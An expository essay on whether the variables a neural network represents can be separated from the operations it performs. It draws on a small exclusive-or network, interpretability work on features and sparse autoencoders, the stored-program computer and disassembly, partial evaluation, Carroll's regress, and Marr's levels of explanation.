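# Whether represented variables and performed operations can be separated in neural networks

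## What counts as a variable and what counts as an operation in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than from code that a person wrote. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The last list is the output, such as a label for the image or a score for every word that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network gets from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the field's work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess.

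A program seems to consist of data and instructions that act on the data. Similarly, a neural network seems to contain quantities that it represents and steps that transform them. But the network computes each of its internal quantities from earlier ones, so on one view, a list of what it represents and an account of what it computes describe the same object. On another view, they are different things that require different tools. Which view is right depends largely on what counts as a variable, what counts as an operation, and what it would take to separate them.

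### Activations, weights and the forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes during a forward pass, and it varies with the input. A weight, or parameter, is a number that training fixes for all inputs and that determines how earlier activations affect later ones.

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias (also a parameter), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, multiple layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. An operation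 is the function, determined by the weights and nonlinearities, that turns earlier activations into later ones.

The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in n-dimensional space, and a basis is a set of directions used to write that point as coordinates. The most obvious basis has one direction per neuron. Rotating the axes would describe the same point with different numbers, but researchers call the neuron basis privileged because ReLU acts on each neuron's coordinate separately, setting negative values to zero, so rotating before ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it.

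Most current language models are transformers, and these are arranged a little differently. For each token (a word or piece of a word) a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one full step, leaving out a rescaling of the vector, as

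h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes how much to draw on each of the others, then adds in a mixture of their information in those proportions. The network recomputes the proportions for every input, so they are activations, even though they control how other activations are combined. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position alone, as MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are biases and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each neuron therefore has a read direction, a row of W₁ along which it measures its input, and a write direction, a column of W₂ along which it adds its output. Nothing in the residual stream itself acts on one coordinate at a time, so, as Barez and colleagues note, its coordinate axes have no special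 status and a meaningful direction may point anywhere.

### A network that computes exclusive-or

A very small network shows all of this at a size where nothing is hidden. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute it: no straight line in the plane leaves (1,0) and (0,1) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two layers are enough. The following solution comes from the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce:

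- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2h2

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) treats the first layer of such a network as a change of coordinates that maps four input points to three. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) map to the same hidden point, so the rest of the network processes them identically. Before ReLU is applied, the three points (0,−1), (1,0) and (2,1) lie on a straight line. The middle point needs a different output from the other two, but no single straight line can separate it from them. ReLU moves (0,−1) to (0,0), so the points are no longer collinear and a single weighted sum can separate the middle point from the others.

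A represented variable is a quantity that has a value for each input, and that some activations carry and later steps use. This network has two such variables between its input and its output. The activation h1 carries the count of inputs that are on, and h2 carries whether both are on. The network performs three operations. It adds the inputs and clips the sum to get h1. It adds the inputs, subtracts one and clips the result to get h2. It then takes the count, subtracting two if both inputs are on, to get the answer.

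Those names involve a choice. The quantity h1 − h2 is 1 if at least one input is on and 0 otherwise, so we could equally describe the hidden layer as holding "at least one is on" and "both are on", with the answer as the first minus the second. This is the same layer in another basis, and the numbers in the table don't change. The count has the advantage that a single neuron computes it.

Trained networks contain circuits similar to this one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either. The paper notes that this arrangement has some of the properties of exclusive-or.

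### The comparison with software

The talk of variables and operations comes from programming, and interpretability researchers took it over deliberately. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, likened a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a program and its neurons, roughly, to registers, the slots in which a processor holds the values it is working on. Anyone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has to invent names for those slots. Voss and colleagues used synthetic images, each built to excite one neuron as strongly as possible, as automatic variable names. In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set the whole comparison out as a table:

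| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Weights |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

No row of the table holds the operation. In the exclusive-or network the number −2 does nothing by itself; it amounts to the instruction "take away twice h2" only inside an architecture that multiplies and adds. An operation therefore straddles the rows for weights and architecture. (Whether ordinary software keeps its own instructions and data apart as neatly as the table suggests is open to doubt.)

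Olah argued that nobody can understand a network by going through its possible inputs, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the input. The weights give a finite description of the network, just as code does for a program. But each weight describes only how one activation affects another, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing what both activations stand for. Olah concluded that breaking activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably the central task of the field, but allowed for an exception. In some special networks, such as transformers with attention layers and no MLP layers, enough of the computation is linear that the operations can be described entirely in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, without intermediate variables.

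Olah's note also points out that variables and operations depend on each other for their meaning, which is central to whether they can be separated. A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are, yet x and y ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them somewhere in the program. The exclusive-or network shows both kinds of dependence. The weight −2 makes sense once one knows that h2 means "both are on", because its role is to cancel the count of two. Conversely, h1 deserves the name "count" partly because the output step treats 2 differently from 1. If the output step only checked whether h1 was above zero, "at least one is on" would be a better name for the same activation.

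Researchers still hope to read a network as one reads a program, but the size of a weight is a poor guide to its function unless one also knows which activations occur together. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer by multiplying out its weights into direct effects of one unit on another. The largest direct effect of the token "IN" on the next token favours "utions", as if to complete a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone who read that weight as an instruction would conclude that the network has a rule that only makes its predictions worse. The paper attributes such weights to the compression of many connections into a narrow residual stream. The researchers could identify this one only by measuring how it affected predictions on real text.

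### Features, circuits and the trouble with definitions

The last row of Olah's table matches a variable to a neuron or "feature direction". Researchers decompose a layer's activations into features. A feature is usually a direction in activation space that they take to represent some property of the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a task. Olah and colleagues gave "feature" and "circuit" their present use in *Zoom In*. One of their examples is a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The features are windows, wheels and car, and the circuit is those three plus the weights that connect them.

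In the next layer, the network has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, along overlapping directions. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. The extra features fit because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Superposition makes the network harder to interpret, because single neurons come to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large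 language models, because neurons can also acquire several meanings for other reasons.

If features lie along unknown, overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector h, it computes a coefficient z for each direction in the dictionary and adds the directions up in those proportions to form a reconstruction ĥ. Training makes the quantity

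‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z|

as small as possible, averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises error. The second charges for every coefficient in use, at a rate λ that the researcher picks, and so drives most of them to zero. Designers usually fix every dictionary direction at length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the charge by pairing tiny coefficients with enormous directions.

A transcoder has the same form as the autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it serves as a sparse replacement for the layer. Both give approximate descriptions, the autoencoder of what is present at one point in the network and the transcoder of the computation from one point to the next.

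The literature does not agree on what a feature is. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of the sparse autoencoder, which is part of the measuring instrument and not of the network under study. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four kinds of object that the field calls features (neurons, directions, dictionary elements and nodes of circuits). They use a looser definition themselves,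 which covers any subspace of a layer's representation, whether or not it means anything. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that satisfying formal definitions are elusive.

Part of the difficulty is that the word "feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that it sometimes refers to a thing inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as being a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind have long distinguished the two, calling the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In the exclusive-or network, the vehicle is the activation h2 and the content is that both inputs are on.

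Even with the ambiguity cleared up, it is harder to say why one direction is a feature and a neighbouring direction is not. Olah considered several answers in the 2022 note and was not satisfied with any of them. If a feature must be a property that people can put into words, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have no words for. If a feature can be any function of the input, then every mixture of features is also a feature, and a detector for "car or cat" counts as much as a detector for cars. By that standard, h1 + 7h2 is a feature of the exclusive-or network. Olah preferred to describe features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but admitted that this is fuzzier.

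Choosing a definition of "feature" also means prejudging whether variables and operations can be separated. Defining a feature as a function of the input builds a computation into the definition, so features and computations are linked by definition. If a feature is instead defined as a direction in activation space, we still have to explain how values get there and what later layers do with them. The term "represented variable" is stricter than either definition because it requires a value, a carrier and a use.

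### Three senses of "separable"

Variables and operations might be separable in any of three senses, and being separable in one sense does not imply being separable in the others.

Two things are **conceptually distinct** if we can distinguish them in a description. The variable h2 in the exclusive-or network means "both are on", and the network computes it as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The product x1 × x2 has the same value on all four inputs, so saying what h2 represents does not specify which function produced it. This kind of separability is modest because it concerns only what people can say about a network. It would hold even if nobody could alter a variable without disturbing an operation, or find one without first finding the other.

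**Independently variable.** By this criterion, a variable and an operation are separate if one can change while the other stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues list activations and parameters as separate targets for intervention, and they distinguish cases where a mechanism's inputs vary while the mechanism stays fixed from cases where the mechanism varies while its inputs stay fixed. Changing the output weight of the exclusive-or network from −2 to −1 changes the operation that reads h1 and h2 but leaves their values the same on every input. The output becomes h1 − h2, which is 0, 1, 1, 1 down the table, so the network now computes inclusive-or, "at least one is on". A variable is less independent of the operation that produces it. Changing the bias of the second hidden neuron from −1 to 0 makes h2 a copy of h1, so the hidden layer no longer represents "both are on" as a separate quantity.

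Variables and operations are **separately identifiable** if one can be found without using information about the other. A sparse autoencoder attempts this for variables, since it trains on recorded activations without using the weights of the network it describes. For the exclusive-or network, its only data would be the hidden points (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Written along the two neurons' axes, the point (2,1) needs coefficients of 2 and 1, which sum to 3. A dictionary with a direction towards (2,1) needs a single coefficient of √5, about 2.24. The sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the coefficients, so it favours a dictionary of two directions, one along (1,0) and one along (2,1), which reproduces all four points exactly. Its features are "exactly one input is on" and "both are on".

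The list omits the count, although a neuron computes it, and the first feature listed is the network's final answer, which the output step has yet to compute. The recorded activations alone don't show that this is the wrong way to divide them up. We can justify preferring the count only by noting that ReLU acts on h1 and h2 separately, which is a fact about the operations. Identifying the variables doesn't automatically identify the operations either. Sharkey and colleagues observe that dictionary methods of this kind decompose the activations entering and leaving a network's mechanisms, and that describing the mechanisms themselves takes further analysis.

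## Does ordinary software keep data and instructions apart?

A program's instructions are stored in memory as numbers, as its data are, and computer designers of the 1940s chose this arrangement deliberately. Olah's table pairs a network's weights with a program's instructions and its activations with the program's memory, which suggests a firmer line between instructions and memory than software has.

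### One memory for numbers and orders

By April 1945, according to a history in Communications of the ACM, the mathematician John von Neumann had drafted a proposal to code programs as numbers and store them with their data in a large rewritable electronic memory. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, which he wrote with Burks and Goldstine a year later, explains why. The instructions for a single-job machine are part of its design, but a general-purpose machine needs new instructions for every job and must store them somewhere. If instructions are coded as numbers and the machine can somehow distinguish them from data, one memory can hold both. Speed was another motive because, as *Reckoners* explains, an electronic processor must receive its instructions as fast as its data.

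A number in memory serves as an instruction when the processor fetches it from the address in its program counter, and as data when an instruction reads or writes it. The program counter is a register that holds an address. The processor fetches the number at that address, decodes it (works out which operation the number stands for) and executes the operation, which may read or write other places in memory. It then moves the counter on and repeats the cycle. In the 1946 design, the machine normally went from place n to place n + 1 for its next instruction, but a conditional order could send it elsewhere depending on the sign of a number.

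A byte's value does not determine whether it is data or an instruction. For example, the byte 0x41 (65 in decimal) is the letter A in ASCII, a standard code for text. In 32-bit code for x86 processors, the family in most PCs, it is an instruction that adds one to the register ECX. In 64-bit x86 code, it is a prefix that modifies the next instruction. The same byte can also be both data and an instruction within a single program. In 32-bit code, the five bytes B8 41 41 41 41 are one instruction that puts the number 1,094,795,585 into the register EAX if the processor starts reading at the first byte. If it starts at the second byte, it reads four instructions that each add one to ECX.

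Early programs also routinely rewrote their own instructions. Burks and colleagues gave the example of interpolation in a table, where a value the machine has just computed determines which entries it needs. They provided an instruction that replaced the address inside another instruction with the result of a calculation. Modern processors compute addresses in registers, so programs rarely need to do this. A web browser still does something similar when it compiles JavaScript at run time, because it writes new machine code into memory as data and then executes it.

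### Telling code from data in a finished program

Instructions and data do not differ in themselves, so a program's bytes alone are not enough to sort them reliably. Disassemblers, the tools that turn bytes back into a list of instructions, attempt this and make mistakes. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues, 2025) attributes the basic difficulty to von Neumann machines, in which code and data are indistinguishable. In the x86 family, instructions also vary from 1 to 15 bytes in length, so a mistake about where one starts can cause the next to be misread.

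The simplest disassembly method, linear sweep, decodes a region of code one instruction after another from start to end. It covers nearly all the code, but if the region also contains data, such as a table of constants, it decodes the data as instructions. Recursive traversal starts at the program's entry point and follows its jumps and calls, much as the processor would, so it skips the data.

Separating data from instructions fails where a program computes the destination of a jump while running. Compilers often turn a statement that chooses among twenty cases into a jump table, a list of twenty code addresses. The program computes an index, looks up the address and jumps there. The list is data, and nothing marks where it ends. Priyadarshan, Nguyen and Sekar (2023), in *Accurate Disassembly of Complex Binaries Without Use of Compiler Metadata*, describe another problem. The compiler may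 place data where the next instruction would normally go after a call to a function that never returns, such as one that shuts the program down.

How much this matters depends on the program. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, compiled 3,788 binaries (finished programs) while recording where the real instructions were, then compared the output of disassemblers with that record. On Linux, the linear-sweep tool objdump found at least 99.9% of the instructions on average, and at least 99.9% of those it reported were real. On OpenSSL, an encryption library with a lot of data in its assembly files, only 85.35% of the reported instructions were real. Recursive traversal on its own made almost no false reports but missed 49.35% of the code on average. Tools use heuristics to find the missing code, most commonly by searching the gaps for byte patterns that usually open a function. This search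 increased code coverage by 31.55%, but only 77.53% of the functions it reported were real.

The averages are high because compilers, by convention, mostly keep data separate from code. Where they mix the two, it is hard to tell from the bytes which is which. A programmer with the source code can tell them apart, but the compiler doesn't preserve the distinction in the finished file.

Obfuscators, which make programs hard to analyse, can exploit this by tricking a disassembler into starting at the wrong byte, where it may find valid but meaningless instructions. To counter this, *DISA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) decodes a possible instruction at every byte and trains a neural network to classify which of these overlapping candidates are real.

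Other remedies depend on what the bytes would do if the processor ran them. Priyadarshan and colleagues flag a stretch as data if running it would break rules that working code must obey, for example by using a pointer that hasn't been set. They flag a stretch as code if its statistics differ sharply from those of data, in which about 30% of bytes are zero. Their error rates are three to four times lower than those of other current tools. Wijayadi and colleagues run the program and record what the processor executes. Everything recorded is certain to be an instruction, but the record omits any code that the run didn't reach. Priyadarshan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 15% of the functions in binaries are never called. The bytes in those functions are instructions only in the sense that the processor would execute them if the program counter reached them.

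### Moving the line

A programmer can also turn a datum into instructions deliberately, without changing what the program computes. Consider a function that raises x to the power n:

- if n = 0, power(x, n) = 1
- otherwise, power(x, n) = x × power(x, n − 1)

Both x and n are data here. Partial evaluation is a technique that runs as much of a program as possible when only some of its inputs are available. Suppose n is 3 and x is still unknown. The test n = 0 fails, so the answer is x × power(x, 2). The test fails again, which gives x × x × power(x, 1), and again, which gives x × x × x × power(x, 0). Now the test succeeds and the last factor is 1. What remains is a new program:

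power3(x) = x × x × x

The specialized program has no n, no test and no call to itself. The 3 that was stored in memory is now represented only by the number of times x appears in the code. In general, a partial evaluator takes a program p with two inputs, s and d, and produces a program pₛ such that pₛ(d) = p(s, d) for every d. Someone who can only feed in values of d and watch the output cannot tell whether s is a stored number or part of the instructions.

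Interpreters do the opposite and turn instructions into data. An interpreter is a program that takes another program as its input and carries it out. When someone runs a Python script in the usual way, the processor's program counter moves through the interpreter's machine code, not the script. The script is therefore data to the processor, even though the interpreter follows it as a list of instructions. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura observed that specialising an interpreter to one particular script, as power was specialised into power3, amounts to compiling the script. This turns the whole script from data into instructions.

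Lisp, a language from the late 1950s, lets programmers do this inside the language. A Lisp program is a list, and lists are also Lisp's ordinary data. The expression (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3. Adding a quote mark, as in '(+ 1 2), keeps it as a list of three items, and the program can replace the plus sign with a multiplication sign before evaluating it.

Some hardware enforces a separation. Machines with a Harvard architecture, such as the Harvard Mark IV of 1952, keep instructions and data in different stores, and many small controllers still do. Arm has also introduced a flag that helps to keep the two apart in memory for programs on microcontrollers more generally. On a Harvard machine, the byte 0x41 is no longer ambiguous, because its store shows how the processor will use it. But such a machine can also run an interpreter that reads its script from the data store, so what the processor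 treats as data can still serve as instructions to a program.

### Stated rules and rules in action

AI researchers in the 1970s argued over whether a system should store its knowledge as statements for a general reasoning program to consult, or as procedures that apply it directly. Terry Winograd's 1975 chapter on the "declarative/procedural controversy" set out the case for each. The blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012) quotes Winograd's view that many things people know are hard to describe in a purely declarative way. For instance, a robot's knowledge of how to stack toy blocks is most naturally written as a program. Winograd also thought that knowledge about how to use other knowledge is extremely difficult to express as free-standing statements, though possible in theory.

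The post takes its clearest example from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner. A database can store the sentence "every human is mortal" and apply general rules of inference to it whenever someone adds a human. Or it can have a special procedure that marks each new human as mortal. Partial evaluation turns the first design into something very like the second by specialising the general inference program to that one sentence.

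The philosopher Jason Stanley concludes that these are merely different ways for a computer to arrive at the same knowledge. The post objects that the sentence states a fact that the procedure leaves implicit. The objection seems right, because the sentence has more uses. Given an immortal being, a reasoner can use the sentence to infer that the being isn't human, whereas the procedure only runs from "human" to "mortal". But the sentence does nothing until some program uses it. In his 1974 paper on frames, *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Marvin Minsky apologised for often proposing representations without specifying the processes that would use them.

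If a procedure can become a statement, perhaps every procedure could, which would leave a system made entirely of data. A short dialogue from 1895 shows why that can't work. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise accept two premises and refuse the conclusion:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
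- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles replies that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise agrees to write that down as a further premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts A, B and C but still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then (E), that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator of *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with millions more to come.

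Each new premise is true, but none brings Achilles closer to concluding Z. The reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and adding premises only gives the reasoner more to draw it from. According to Abeles and Moktefi's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual conclusion that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms.

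Every style of formal logic has at least one rule of inference, but the regress doesn't show which principles must be rules rather than axioms. One style has many axioms and a single rule, while another, natural deduction, has several rules and no axioms.

A computer's designer can choose which operations to wire into its circuits, but some must be wired in. Storing the sentence "0x41 means add one to ECX" in memory would only give the processor more bytes to decode. An interpreter can run a script, and another interpreter can run the first, but the chain has to end in circuits that carry out instructions without another program to interpret them. Burks and colleagues described a machine's elementary operations as the ones wired into it, and noted that a designer could leave out multiplication and have the machine perform it as a series of additions.

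### Weights and activations on real hardware

During a forward pass, a trained network separates weights from activations more cleanly than most software separates instructions from data. The weights are read-only, while the activations change with every input. No step overwrites a weight in the way that the orders of 1946 overwrote one another, and telling a file of weights from the activations computed with them takes no disassembler. This separation lasts only as long as the forward pass. Training repeatedly runs the network, measures its error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, so the weights are variables in the training program.

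In another way, weights are not much like instructions, because a network has no program counter to select among them. An ordinary program executes one branch and skips another, whereas a standard transformer uses all of its attention and MLP weights on every token, in a fixed order. (Mixture-of-experts models, which compute scores to choose a few MLP blocks for each token, are a partial exception.) The input changes how much each weight matters. In the exclusive-or network, the input (1,0) makes h2 zero, so the weight −2 adds nothing to the answer, yet the computer still does the multiplication. The tracing method of Wijayadi and colleagues would help little here, because a trace would list the same weights on every run and wouldn't show which of them made a difference.

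Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs). The GPU instructions that do most of the computation load numbers from two arrays, multiply them in pairs and add up the products, whatever the numbers represent. In an MLP layer, one array holds weights and the other holds activations. In an attention layer, both arrays sometimes hold activations, and the same kind of routine multiplies them. The GPU's code treats both weights and activations as data. If an engineer loads different weights of the same shape, the network may behave completely differently even though the GPU instructions stay the same.

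The exclusive-or network can take either form. A general program for two-layer networks of that size would read nine numbers from a file: four weights and two biases for the hidden layer (1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and −1), and two weights and a bias for the output (1, −2 and 0). Partially evaluating the program with that file produces the three formulas for h1, h2 and y, with −2 written into the code. Both versions give the same output for every input.

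Whether something is an instruction or a datum therefore depends on which machine one has in mind:

| Machine | What it carries out | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Processor running Python | The interpreter's machine code | The script and the script's values |
| Python interpreter | The script | The script's values |
| GPU | Compiled matrix routines | Weights and activations |
| Network architecture, seen as an interpreter | Weights | Activations |
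| Training program | Its rule for updating weights | Weights |

Weights act as instructions in a forward pass because they determine what each layer does to the activations. One could object to the fourth row because an architecture multiplies by whatever weights it is given, which makes them look like operands there as well. But a processor's circuits also take the bits of an instruction as input signals, and those bits are still instructions because they determine what the processor does to everything else.

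"Distinct" here describes a difference in role relative to a machine. Relative to the exclusive-or network's architecture, −2 is part of an operation and h2 is a variable. An engineer who calls both of them data is talking about the GPU and doesn't contradict Olah. The difference isn't arbitrary, because once the machine is specified, there is a fact about which operations it performed and what it performed them on. For a processor, a trace can establish that fact.

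Knowing that activations act as data doesn't tell us where one variable ends and the next begins. Olah pointed out that reverse engineers face this problem in ordinary memory, which they have to divide into variables before they can interpret it. Wang and colleagues designed their disassembler to find the boundaries of memory blocks, which are stretches of memory that each correspond to one data structure in the source code. It looks for these boundaries in the program's instructions rather than in the stored values. A neural network picks out the instructions that access the edge of a block, and a further analysis tracks the addresses those instructions use. This improved precision by 18.5% over an earlier system's hand-written heuristics, which also relied on operations by assuming that arithmetic on an address never leads out of its block.

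## How did Marr and the early connectionists relate representation to process?

Anyone who divides a machine's memory into variables must also ask what form their values take, because the form affects which operations are easy. The neuroscientist David Marr made that question part of a general method for explaining systems that process information. A few years later the connectionists, who modelled the mind with artificial neural networks, described knowledge and processing as one thing. Marr's position and theirs concern different kinds of representation, though they sound opposed.

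### The cash register

Marr (1982), in *Vision*, held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. His main example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout.

The top level, the computational theory, covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with an item should cost the same as the item. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the shopper's spending on it back to zero. Together these conditions define addition. A register that multiplied would charge nothing for an item bought along with nothing, since zero times any price is zero.

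The middle level covers how the device does the computation, which involves choosing a representation for the input and output and an algorithm that turns the input into the output. A cash register usually works with Arabic numerals. It adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device. A child who adds on paper by the same rules runs the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children.

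### Choosing a representation and an algorithm

Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. The Arabic numeral system is a representation, and "37" is a description of a number in that system. Interpretability researchers often use "representation" for the activations that a network produces on a given input, which Marr would call a description.

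| Arabic | Binary | Roman |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 100101 | XXXVII |
| 64 | 1000000 | LXIV |
| 100 | 1100100 | C |

Marr concluded that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. The Arabic numeral 37 makes explicit that the number is 3 × 10 + 7, while the binary numeral 100101 makes explicit that it is 32 + 4 + 1. In binary, a power of 2 is a single 1 followed only by zeros, so a reader can see at once that 64 (1000000) is a power of 2 and 37 is not. A reader of the Arabic numerals has to work this out, for example by halving the number repeatedly to see whether it reaches 1 without passing through another odd number. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals but hard to recognize in binary, where 100 is written 1100100. Roman numerals give the first few powers of 10 a letter each (I, X,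 C, M), but they make multiplication very awkward.

A designer can usually choose among many representations, and the choice of algorithm often depends critically on the representation. The rule about carrying, for example, doesn't apply to Roman numerals, which have no columns to carry between. But even with a fixed representation, several algorithms are possible. To add 37 and 58 in Arabic numerals, one can start from the right, where 7 + 8 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. Or one can start from the left, where 30 + 50 is 80, then add 7 + 8 to get 15, and 80 + 15 is 95. Marr lists efficiency, tolerance of slightly inaccurate data and suitability for the available hardware as reasons to prefer one algorithm to another.

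Representation and algorithm are separate choices, since choosing a representation doesn't determine the algorithm. But a designer has to make them together, because an algorithm written for one representation will usually fail on another. Marr's example is the choice of number system for a computer. Binary suits electronic circuits, but people want to type and read decimal numbers. General-purpose computers mostly convert to binary, calculate, and convert back. Pocket calculators and business computers of the time mostly worked in decimal throughout, which avoided the conversions but made the circuits less efficient.

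The exclusive-or network shows the same dependence. If its hidden layer represents the number of inputs that are on, the output step must subtract twice the value of "both are on". If the layer represents "at least one is on" instead, the output step must subtract that value only once, so changing the representation also requires changing an output weight.

Marr's argument has a limit that matters for networks. The representation in the middle level is a representation of the process's input and output, and Marr's three points don't deal with the values in between. The two ways of adding 37 and 58 start and end with the same numerals, but one produces a carried 1 along the way and the other produces 80. The hidden activations of a network are intermediate values like these. So the cash register shows that different algorithms can share their endpoints. It does not show that they can share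 all their variables. (Researchers have since described trained networks that share a representation but not an algorithm.)

### How tightly the levels fit together

Marr described the three levels as only loosely coupled. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gave an earlier version with four levels and called them nearly independent. Mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories formed one level and algorithms formed another, and the algorithms were not paired with a representation.

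Even in that version the independence was only partial, because the problem determines what to compute but the available mechanisms help determine the algorithm. For example, several algorithms can compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies and has a single mathematical definition. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the Fast Fourier transform, which is serial, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method.

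Marr's work on depth perception is a case closer to neural networks. To judge depth from two eyes, a visual system has to match each item in the left eye's image with the same item in the right eye's. The difference between the item's positions in the two images, called the disparity, indicates how far away it is. Marr and Tomaso Poggio took two constraints on this matching from the physical world. A mark on a surface is in one place at a time, so each item can have at most one disparity. Matter holds together, so disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere.

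They then built a network in which each unit represented one possible match. Units for rival matches of the same item inhibited each other, and units for neighbouring matches at the same disparity excited each other. The network's stable states were exactly those that satisfied both constraints. The representation and the process were chosen jointly, as in the cash register example, because mutual inhibition could enforce the first constraint only if rival matches had separate units.

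Other algorithms can satisfy the same constraints, and Marr reported in *Vision* that the brain doesn't use this one. The evidence came mainly from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Algorithms that agree on easy cases tend to fail in very different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need.

The Marr and Poggio network encoded its two constraints only in its pattern of excitatory and inhibitory connections, with no separate statement of them for another process to consult. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed that knowledge in general might be encoded this way.

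### Knowledge in the connections

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* contrasts connectionist networks with mainstream AI. A conventional program might store the sentence "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" and apply a rule that derives p from any sentence of the form "p and q". A connectionist network encodes information in lists of activations and weights, and processes it as activity spreads through the connections.

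In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton distinguished a model's active representation, the pattern of activation over its units at a given moment, from its stored knowledge. In most earlier models, stored knowledge was a static copy of such a pattern, and remembering meant finding the copy and moving it into working memory. Their networks instead stored only connection strengths that could re-create the patterns, so using knowledge was "part and parcel of the processing itself".

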